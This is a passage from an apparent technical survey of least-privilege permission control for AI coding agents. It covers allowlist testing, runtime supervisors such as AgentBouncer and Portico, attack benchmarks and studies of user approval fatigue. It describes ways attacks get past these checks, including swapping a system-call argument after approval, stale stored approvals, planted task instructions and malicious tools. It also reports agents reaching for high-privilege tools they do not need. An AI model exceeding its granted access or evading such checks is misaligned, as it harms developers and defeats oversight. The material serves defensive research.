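*A*(*C*<sup>−p</sup>) ⊊ *A*(*C*).

The last condition matters because permissions can overlap. If the file also requests read access to the whole directory that contains the archive, the agent can still read the archive after the permission for the archive alone is removed. A successful run would then not show that the agent could work without reading the archive. The functional tests also have to come from someone other than the author of the instruction file, who could otherwise define success to include the upload.

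Shi, Chen and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 instruction files containing attacks and 85 benign ones. It flagged every file containing an attack and three of the benign ones. Checking a benign file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

Every file was tested on the same renaming task, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Renaming a function requires almost nothing beyond the baseline, so nearly any further permission was bound to be unnecessary, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive. The low number of false alarms is harder to explain, because real instruction files often request build tools that renaming doesn't need, and Aletheia should flag those too. The baseline may already have covered many of these tools. Aletheia also can't flag a file if the run with full permissions fails. Shi, Chen and colleagues plan a test on varied tasks, which would measure Aletheia's accuracy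 better.

The same method can test an ordinary allowlist. It takes *n* + 1 runs for *n* removable entries, so a list of 20 needs 21 runs. It takes more if the tester repeats each run to allow for chance. A successful run without a permission shows that the agent can complete the task without it. A failed run is weaker evidence that the permission is needed, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. Failed runs are therefore worth repeating before the tester decides that a permission has to stay.

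An agent that can do without each of several permissions separately may still fail when all of them are removed. For example, if either of two editing tools can do the renaming, the agent succeeds when one is removed but can't edit the file when both are. To shrink a whole list, the tester should therefore remove permissions one at a time, leaving out each unnecessary one before testing the next. In this example, the result depends on the order, because whichever tool is tested first is removed and the other stays. Both possible lists are minimal, since nothing more can be removed from either.

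### Several minimal sets for one task

Suppose another project on the developer's machine has a copy of the newer library. The agent could then upgrade with either of these additions to the starting policy:

- write to the library directory, and connect to `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`
- write to the library directory, and read the other project's files

Neither set contains the other, and removing any permission from either one stops that way of upgrading, so a removal test cannot determine which set to grant. If the other project is confidential, the developer may prefer the download. If the machine holds secrets that must not leave it, the local copy is safer.

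Let *T* be the operations that a task needs and *A*(*F*) the operations that a set of permissions *F* allows. The set is sufficient if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. More than one set can be minimal when there are different ways of doing the task. Xu shows that this also happens when the steps are fixed, because online services offer permissions in ready-made bundles.

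Both BigQuery scopes from the previous section are minimal in this sense for reading a project's description. Google could reduce these to a single minimal option by adding a permission for the description alone.

Xu searched for such ties in the permission tables of Microsoft Graph and of Google's programming interfaces:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no single smallest set |
|---|---|---|
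| Microsoft Graph, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all operations on one kind of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The highest rate is based on only 24 tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, for instance by grouping operations with similar addresses, so the percentages reflect how the two companies have divided their permissions rather than what agents do. Many tasks also shared a tie, so the 147 affected tasks for work accounts involved only 51 different ties.

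Tied permission sets can differ greatly in how many operations they allow. For example, either of two Microsoft permissions lets an application list and create records of which applications have access to an organisation's data. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level, 4, but one covers 355 operations and the other 11. Most administrators would choose the one that covers 11.

Other cases are less clear and involve the same trade-off as the BigQuery scopes. For managing application registrations, one minimal set allows 243 operations, 153 of which change something, while the alternative allows 297 operations, only 20 of which change something.

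Xu also tested how well six frontier models choose from a list of sufficient permission sets. In 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal set 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was no riskier on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services within reach, and access to administrative functions. A benchmark that only checks whether the choice was minimal would miss these cases.

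Choosing from a list is easier than writing a policy from scratch (as in AuthBench) or picking tools mid-task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Whoever approves the permissions should therefore see the alternatives and what each allows, as Xu recommends. MiniScope, for example, could show all the tied sets instead of just the one its solver returns. Operation counts seem to help models too. In another of Xu's experiments, where every option was minimal, models chose the set with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when given only the permissions' names, and 79.9% when also given the number of operations.

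### Estimating what the logs have missed

Completion and removal tests cover only the tasks that someone has run. For repeated work, an administrator can use the logs to estimate how often the next run will need a permission that no earlier run needed. Suppose the logs cover *n* runs, and *Q* permissions appear in exactly one of them. The next run should then need about

*Q* / *n*

new permissions on average.

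This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where it estimates the chance that the next test will reveal something new. For an allowlist, each permission corresponds to a species and each run to a sample. A run can use several permissions, so the log should count each permission at most once per run. Ecologists call such records incidence data, as *Inventory statistics meet big data* explains.

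Shuffling the *n* runs into a random order shows why the formula works. If a permission appears in only one run, that run has a 1/*n* chance of coming last, in which case the permission is new there. With *Q* such permissions, the last run contains *Q*/*n* new ones on average. If the work stays the same, the next run should contain nearly as many.

The algebra gives the same result. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a run needs permission *i*. The expected number of permissions that appear for the first time in run *n* is

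Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>,

because each must be absent from the first *n* − 1 runs and present in the last. The expected number that appear in exactly one of the *n* runs is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *n* *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>,

since that one run can be any of the *n*. Dividing the second sum by *n* gives the first. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives this for samples of one animal at a time. It also holds for runs that use many permissions, even if some tend to occur together, because expected values add up regardless.

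Suppose an administrator has logs of 200 test repairs, and 14 permissions appear in only one of them. The expected number of new permissions in the next run is then about 14 / 200 = 0.07, or about one every 14 runs. That rate is probably acceptable if someone is there to answer requests, but an agent that runs unattended once a night would meet an unexpected refusal about every two weeks.

The probability that the next run is interrupted can be lower than 7%, because one run may need several new permissions. The administrator can estimate it by counting the runs that contain at least one of the 14 permissions and dividing by 200. The estimate is 14 / 200, or 7%, if each permission comes from a different run, but 2 / 200, or 1%, if all 14 come from two unusual runs.

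The 3/*n* rule from the previous section applies to one particular permission, while the Good–Turing estimate covers all the rare ones together.

The administrator should generalise the log entries before counting them. If fifty runs each write to a different file in `tests/`, counting each file separately adds 50 to *Q*, even if the allowlist will have only one entry for the directory.

Logs can also make the estimate too low, because the procedure for building an allowlist keeps only runs that produced correct results and so excludes runs that failed because a permission was missing. For this estimate, the administrator should include failed runs and any refused requests that the task needed.

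The estimate does not hold for new kinds of task. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* states the underlying assumption that the observations are a random sample from one population. The shuffling argument also depends on this assumption, because it requires that the next run could have come anywhere in the sequence. Suppose the team has used the agent for 200 test repairs and now asks it to publish a release. The agent may need a signing key, a token and permission to upload files in nearly every such run. The figure of 0.07 came entirely from test repairs, so it gives no information about how many new permissions publishing will require. A change of model or package index can cause the same problem even if users' requests stay the same.

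A simple check is to sort the runs by date, build the list from the first 150, and count the new permissions in the last 50. If 12 permissions appeared exactly once in the first 150 runs, the estimate is 12/150, or 0.08 new permissions per run, which gives at most about 4 in the last 50. If those runs used 10 new permissions, the work has probably changed, and the administrator should make a separate estimate for each kind of task.

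## Widening permissions while the agent works

Even a well-tested allowlist will sometimes lack a permission that a run needs. In the example, `pip install` fails because the starting policy refuses all network connections and protects the library directory. Granting the agent another permission while it works, called run-time widening, would let it continue. But by then the agent has read text that an attacker may have planted. Progent detects when a revised set of tool rules would expand an agent's permissions, but someone still has to decide whether the expansion is justified.

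### Pausing a system call

A process can't loosen its seccomp filter once the filter is in place. Linux offers a way around this called user notification. For chosen system calls, the filter can neither allow nor refuse the call but pause it and leave the decision to a separate process, the supervisor. The filter stays the same throughout the run, while the supervisor can refuse a connection now and allow it a minute later. The procedure is:

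1. The filter returns a "notify" result for the supervised calls, such as `openat` and `connect`.
2. When a program makes one of these calls, the kernel pauses it and sends the supervisor a message with the call's number and arguments.
3. If an argument is a pointer, the supervisor reads the text it points to from the program's memory. Unlike the filter, the supervisor can therefore find out which file or address the program asked for.
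4. The supervisor returns an error, carries out the operation itself, or tells the kernel to continue with the call.

If no supervisor is attached, the call fails as though it did not exist, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. A missing supervisor therefore doesn't leave the program unrestricted.

Telling the kernel to continue is risky when an argument is a pointer. Suppose a program asks to open `tests/test_export.py`, and the supervisor reads the path and approves it. Before the kernel reads the path itself, another thread of the same program replaces it with the path of a private SSH key. The kernel then opens the key. The Linux man-pages warn that the notification mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy", and recommend it only where a more privileged supervisor does something that the kernel would not let the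 program do itself.

A supervisor can avoid the problem by acting on the copy it checked, as Sandlock does for network connections. For a file, it opens the path itself and hands the open file to the program. Plain numeric arguments are safe to check in the ordinary way because the program can't change them while the call is paused.

### AgentBouncer's decisions

*AgentBouncer*, published in November 2026, uses user notification to control a coding agent's system calls, with a language model making the difficult decisions. The supervisor handles each request in this order:

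1. If the model has already decided an identical request during this run, the supervisor reuses the answer.
2. If the request matches a fixed profile, the supervisor allows it. The profile has 60 entries that suit almost any task, such as running programs in `/bin` and reading shared libraries in `/lib`.
3. If the model has approved a whole directory or the first part of a web address, the supervisor allows requests of the same type within it.
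4. Otherwise the model decides, and the supervisor keeps the answer until the run ends.

The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for that call, and the permission request. It doesn't receive tool output, because an attacker could easily plant text there. It judges whether the task needs the request and whether the request is safe. It refuses unsafe requests even if the task needs them, and approves safe requests that are clearly necessary. When the need is less obvious, the model has to be more certain that the request is harmless before approving it.

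The same request can therefore get different answers depending on the task. An agent that has to add a directory to the shell's search path may append a line to `~/.bashrc`, which the shell runs when it starts, but the model should refuse that write if the task is to update a README. The model can let the agent write a scratch script in `/tmp` before anyone knows what the script is for, since the write does no harm. This leniency suits open-ended work because the reason for a step may only become clear later.

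A refused call fails with an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the command keeps running. AgentBouncer also notes the refusal in the tool's output, so the agent can identify what went wrong.

The address and port in a `connect` call don't give the model enough information to judge network traffic, so AgentBouncer permits connections only within the machine and to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and submits its method, full address and contents to the model for a decision. In the example, the model would see that `pip install`, run during a test repair, is asking to read the library's page on `pypi.org`, and could distinguish this from a request that sends the contents of a configuration file to an unknown server.

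### A test with 340 attacks

The researchers took 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files or stealing credentials, and tried each by four routes:

- an instruction in the task description to run a harmful command
- a tool that does what it advertises but also causes harm
- a harmful script already on the machine, with an instruction to run it
- harmful code in the repository that runs with the tests

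They paired each of the resulting 340 attacks with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues that uses hidden tests to check the agent's repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent and AgentBouncer's decision model.

The table compares AgentBouncer with five other defences. The last two columns come from runs without an attack.

| Defence | Method | Attack success rate | Task success rate | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
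|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.41% | 71.47% | |
| AgentSpec | Handwritten rules on tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | A classifier checks the initial prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | A classifier checks each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift | A model checks tool calls against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | A model reviews system events and kills harmful processes | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
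| AgentBouncer | A model decides system calls before they run | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

With AgentBouncer, the agent completed 62 of 85 tasks (72.94%), about one more than the success rate without a defence would give. This difference and some of the other small ones in that column are probably due to chance.

One attack used a tool called `validate_patch`, which checked a patch and then deleted `/etc/gshadow`, a file of group passwords. Drift allowed the tool call because it looked harmless. AgentSentinel detected the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, so the tool finished its check and the agent completed the task. In total, AgentSentinel acted too late in 24 attacks and stopped another 37 only after they had taken partial effect.

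AgentSpec stopped many attacks with a rule against any command that invoked `python`. The rule also prevented the agent from running tests, so it often submitted code it had hardly tested.

### What the fixed profile can do alone

The researchers also ran AgentBouncer without the model, refusing everything the fixed profile did not cover. No attack succeeded, but the task success rate fell from 72.94% to 8.24%. The few remaining successes occurred only because the benchmark accepts a patch from an agent that never managed to change the source files. Counting only runs in which the agent changed those files, the success rate was zero.

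This is the best evidence so far that decisions during the run can preserve an agent's usefulness. However, it exaggerates the weakness of fixed limits, because the fixed profile didn't let the agent write to the repository. The starting policy for the example task allows writes to both the repository and a temporary directory. With a fixed profile that allowed both, the agent would probably complete many more tasks, and attacks on system files, credentials and outside servers would still be blocked. The experiment didn't test such a profile, so it can't show how much of the gap only a model could close.

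The profile also makes the model practical to use. Tasks without an attack involved an average of 28,167 decisions each. The profile settled 96.69% of them and stored answers settled 3.28%, which left an average of 7.8 per task for the model. Those took about 25 seconds.

The stored answers are important despite their small percentage. Without them, the model would have had to make about 930 decisions even with the profile, which would have taken 51 minutes. A single decision about a temporary directory can cover the dozens of files that a test run may write there.

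AgentBouncer still increased the average running time by 79%, from about 60 seconds to 108, and the cost by $0.0036. AgentSentinel, which called its model 63.7 times per task, increased the time by 356%. A 47-second delay is easy to accept when an agent works unattended, but harder when someone is waiting for a small change.

### The attacks that still succeeded

Thirty-six of the 340 attacks got through. Most of these were steps that weren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. No attacks succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories.

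Some failures came from missing information. The model is told that a program is trying to write to `~/.bashrc` but not what the program would write, and 5 of 20 attacks on that file succeeded. Attacks also succeeded more often through routes that let the attacker influence the task description (14.12%) than through the other two (7.06%), because the model relies on that description to judge what is necessary.

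Stored answers caused two of the failures. In one, the model let `grep` read a harmless file about the processor and extended the approval to everything under `/sys`. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without a new decision. A stored approval can also go out of date. If the model approves running a script and an attacker then changes it, the supervisor will let the new version start, although its later requests may still need a decision.

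Without an attack, 3.42% of harmless tool calls had at least one false denial, but few of those calls failed as a result. For example, `ls` tries to look up the names of files' owners in `/etc/passwd`, and prints their numeric user IDs if it can't.

A second model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave similar protection, with an attack success rate of 7.65%. But the test used only one agent, mini-swe-agent, and a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knew the system could look for requests that the model tends to approve, or try to change a call's arguments after the check. The paper recommends combining AgentBouncer with least-privilege access control because AgentBouncer offers no formal guarantee.

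### Taking permissions back

AgentBouncer's approvals last until the run ends. If its model allowed `pip install` to read from `pypi.org` and extended the approval to the whole site, code in the tests could keep downloading from there after the installation. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a system that withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends.

Before a run, someone writes a contract for Portico. It lists the agent's starting permissions, the extra ones it may request, the event that ends each extra permission, and anything always forbidden. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command. When it requests the second file, Portico finds a matching rule and issues a handle, a reference that works only for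 that file and that kind of access, and only until the permission ends. After the relevant tests pass, the handle disappears from the agent's tools, and Portico rejects any attempt to use it again.

An attacker could defeat this arrangement if the agent decided when a subtask had ended. Portico therefore relies on events the model can't fake, such as the results of tests Portico launched, a signal from the program managing the workflow, or a person's decision. If the model writes that the subtask is complete or still in progress, the permission doesn't change.

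Timing matters here, as it does for paused system calls, because a permission may end after an operation is approved but before it takes effect. Portico avoids this in the tests by handling one request at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to recheck the handle immediately before the operation.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse the old permission, Portico refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. Six further cases involved an attempted forbidden write. Portico stopped all six and the other version stopped none. These results follow almost directly from the design, so they confirm that the software works as intended, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission.

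The grants recovered most of the work that a narrow starting policy prevented. One set of tests contained 37 coding tasks, many of which needed something outside the starting permissions, and ran each five times:

| Permissions | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Starting permissions only | 21% |
| Starting permissions with temporary grants | 87% |
| A fixed allowlist with broader access throughout | 97% |

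Withdrawing permissions reduced task completion. Portico completed 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave no way to renew it, and some agents didn't request it again.

Portico can grant only what the contract already lists, which is awkward when nobody can list the task's needs in advance. But a rule can be more general than the task. A developer who didn't foresee this upgrade could still have written that the agent may request newer versions of libraries the project already uses.

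Withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what the agent did with it. The agent still has the contents of any file it has read, and any library it has installed stays on the disk.

### Agents that use more than they need

All of this matters more because agents do not reliably choose the narrowest permission that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents often chose more powerful tools than they needed in a test of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario in this benchmark, ToolPrivBench, offers six tools, any of which can do the task. Three have ordinary privileges and three have excessive ones, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a safety check.

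In a test by Yang and colleagues, the first call to an ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and they count it as overreaching if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The overreach rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Errors caused much of the overreach. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. A tight allowlist may cause the same behaviour, since a refusal is also a failed call. The benchmark didn't test refusals, and an agent might respond more cautiously to "permission denied" than to a lost connection. Even so, the risk is another reason for error messages to name the missing permission.

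Newer models also select more tools than a task needs. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, written instructions for a task and a long list of tools. Depending on the model, 44% to 61% of selections included tools outside the smallest sufficient set. This measure is strict, since it counts a selection that has even one unnecessary tool. The models also only had to name the tools they would use.

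Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't seem to help with overreach. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with one such method. Both refused far more harmful requests afterwards, but one overreached only slightly less and the other overreached more. This makes sense, because a request to update a calendar is harmless whichever tool the agent uses.

### Showing the agent each tool's privilege

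An agent may choose a powerful tool because the list doesn't indicate which tools are powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) ran all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models with a short label after each tool's description, such as "Privilege: write, cost 3/10". They also tried instructing the models to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after an error, to stay at the same privilege level first. As a control, they replaced the privilege labels with typical response times in the same format.

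Labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B:

| Added information | Used a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

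The labels cut early overreach by 19.3 percentage points, but the share of runs that used a high-privilege tool at some point barely changed. The logs from a task to publish an article show why. Without labels, the agent tried one ordinary tool, received the temporary error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before switching. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool successfully.

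On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the overreach. Combining them with the instruction raised the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool on seven of the eight models, though the instruction alone did as well or better on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With labels, Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it called more tools that did not exist.

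The benchmark favours agents that retry, because every ordinary tool works on the second call. In real work, some tools keep failing, and a more powerful one may then be the right choice. For example, retrying `pip install` will never work in a sandbox that blocks the network.

Labels are easy to add and don't have to be exact. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, two smaller models kept most of the benefit. But the labels have to come from someone trustworthy, because the operator of a malicious tool could give it a low cost. The agent can also ignore any label, so the harness still has to block what the policy forbids.

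### Training for restraint

Developers can also train the preference into the model. Yang and colleagues first trained small Qwen models on examples comparing the tools' privileges, then rewarded them for completing simulated tasks without powerful tools. Qwen3-8B's overreach rate fell from 64.9% in the main test to 27.0%. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool-use tests changed little.

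Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,500 tasks that involved real commands and tool calls. A program scored every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reaching outside the environment and reading secrets. If *z* is the highest score a run reaches on one of these, and *r* is the level its task requires, the excess is

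max(*z* − *r*, 0).

The training penalised only this excess, so the model could write a file without penalty when the task required it. The penalty also covered attempts that the environment blocked, because otherwise the model could have learned to try everything and rely on the sandbox.

After training, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48% on 500 new tasks. Most of that gain came from runs that had previously failed, because runs that succeeded with too much authority fell only from 4.56% to 0.79%. The trained model was the best of three training attempts. It reached 97.63% on a smaller set of tasks, while the other two reached about 86%.

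The restraint did not carry over well to ToolPrivBench. With the benchmark's ordinary prompt, the model overreached in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% afterwards. Another 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark, lowered this to 38.1%, and adding a least-privilege instruction lowered it to 26.7%. A model may therefore learn restraint in familiar situations but lose much of it in unfamiliar ones, which open-ended tasks can easily lead to. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes in place around a trained model.

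### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a system that combines several of these ideas. An agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds that its owner sets. Each borrowed permission uses up a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The system tells the agent in advance how much budget a permission will use, and the agent can save budget by returning it early. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws everything the agent has borrowed.

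Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

*s* × (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … ),

where each *w* is the weight of a borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out. With one of the three, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. No budget can buy the third.

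Suppose an agent must fix a failing build in a public repository after reading issues that anyone could have written. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access to a public repository also lets the agent send information out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, requests write access only after finding the fault, and returns both permissions six minutes later, it uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

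The numbers are illustrative, and the proposal has no experimental results. It depends partly on agents responding to costs, and the October test by Parkinson and colleagues suggests that many agents would respond only weakly without an instruction. That test used fixed labels and no budget, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if overspending ended its access. The forbidden combinations would stay blocked even if the agent ignored all costs, provided that the system controlled every route the agent could act through.

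### The refused download in the example

The developer could prepare for the missing library with a rule, like the ones in Portico's contracts, that lets the agent request newer versions of libraries the project already uses from the public package index. Limiting requests to existing libraries prevents planted text from introducing a package of the attacker's choice. The harness should take the list of libraries from the repository as it was before the run, because the agent can edit the list during the run.

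When `pip install` fails, the error message names the blocked host, `pypi.org`, and the protected library directory. The agent then requests both for one command. If the library were called `exportlib`, the resulting grant might be:

```
Command   pip install --only-binary :all: "exportlib>=3.2"
Network   read from pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org
Writing   the project's library directory
Ends      when the command exits, or after five minutes
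```

The agent asked for one host, but the grant also includes the index's file host. The `--only-binary` option limits `pip` to prebuilt packages, so it doesn't run the publisher's build code while it has network access.

The harness starts the installation in a new process with these permissions. The agent's other commands keep the starting policy, so code in the repository can't use the connection while it is open. When the process exits, the harness closes the connection and protects the library directory again. It then runs the test offline with the new version. If the agent needs another download, it has to make another request.

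The expiry limits what the agent can download next, but not what the new library can do. The library's code now runs inside the sandbox with every test, and it will run with the developer's own permissions if the developer uses the same environment outside the sandbox. If `exportlib` is available only as source code, the rule doesn't cover it, so the harness has to pass the request to the developer.

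## Asking the user to approve

The harness passes on a request, such as the one for a source-only `exportlib`, by showing the developer an approval prompt to answer before the action runs. The prompt protects the developer only if they can tell when to refuse.

Research on phones and web browsers raised doubts about relying on user approval long before coding agents existed. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app listed at installation. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and adds that, with agents, the information a user needs to judge an action may lie in earlier steps. Agents also ask for approval much more often than phones do,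 and users pay less attention as the prompts accumulate, a decline called approval fatigue.

### A test with 1,053 paid testers

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

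The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's approval classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
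| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but some of the decline may be because testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts more often. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

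Anthropic commissioned the study and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers usually are, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also gives no figures for harmless commands that the testers or the classifier refused in these sessions, so the comparison covers only one kind of error.

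The result therefore applies to people who click through prompts as users ordinarily do. Anthropic concedes in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Approvals and allow rules in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic (the earlier post gave 93%). But they reject 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting.

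Many users also change their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by hand, a share growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

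Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The allow rules are better evidence for this, because users who write them approve commands they haven't seen.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

If 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the rest, an approval rate of 99.9%. That is higher than the 97% rate for Claude Code's users, so their rate alone can't show that they are careless.

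Let *q* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous prompts that the user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *qd* − (1 − *q*)*f*.

With *q* = 0.001, *qd* is at most 0.001, so a user who detects every danger has an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than one who detects none. The rate depends almost entirely on *f*, how often users turn down harmless requests.

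If users approve 97% of the 10,000 prompts, they refuse 300. If they detect 13.6% of the ten dangerous ones, about 1.4 of those refusals stop a dangerous command, and more than eight dangerous commands still run. Refusing 3% of prompts at random would stop 0.3 dangerous commands on average. The other refusals may also be reasonable, since a user may turn down a harmless command because the agent has chosen a poor approach.

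This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines real users' approval rate with paid testers' detection rate and assumes the figure of 10 in 10,000. It does show that an organisation should measure whether its own developers' approvals protect anything. To do that, it would have to occasionally show them a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did.

### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

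*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats on average.

They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the game made detection easier. About 34% of the commands were threats, players knew that the game was testing them on exactly this, and they had no other work to do. Threats are much rarer in real work. The game is therefore more useful for comparing types of threat than for estimating how many a developer would miss:

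| Type of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package with a deceptively similar name | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% |

Players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. This command runs whatever script the project stores as "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The agent's history showed the whole script just above the prompt. Running `pytest` in the example task carries the same risk.

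Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which clears old build output, 45% of the time. Many seem to have judged commands by how alarming they looked. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

### What 203 developers report

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Their most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This was most common for access to the internet and connected tools (36%) and least common for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

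Respondents who reviewed their agents' code closely were not much more careful when approving actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer who reads every line of a patch may therefore still miss a command that read a private key, because the command does not appear in the patch.

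Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make users review actions more closely either. Among respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some experienced users may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead of studying each prompt.

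These habits are self-reported, and quick approval is sometimes reasonable, such as when a command is familiar and harmless. The survey also had no question about which actions respondents had already allowed through their settings. Its results don't measure how many dangerous requests these developers would miss, but they make it less likely that the low detection in Anthropic's study was due only to the test setting.

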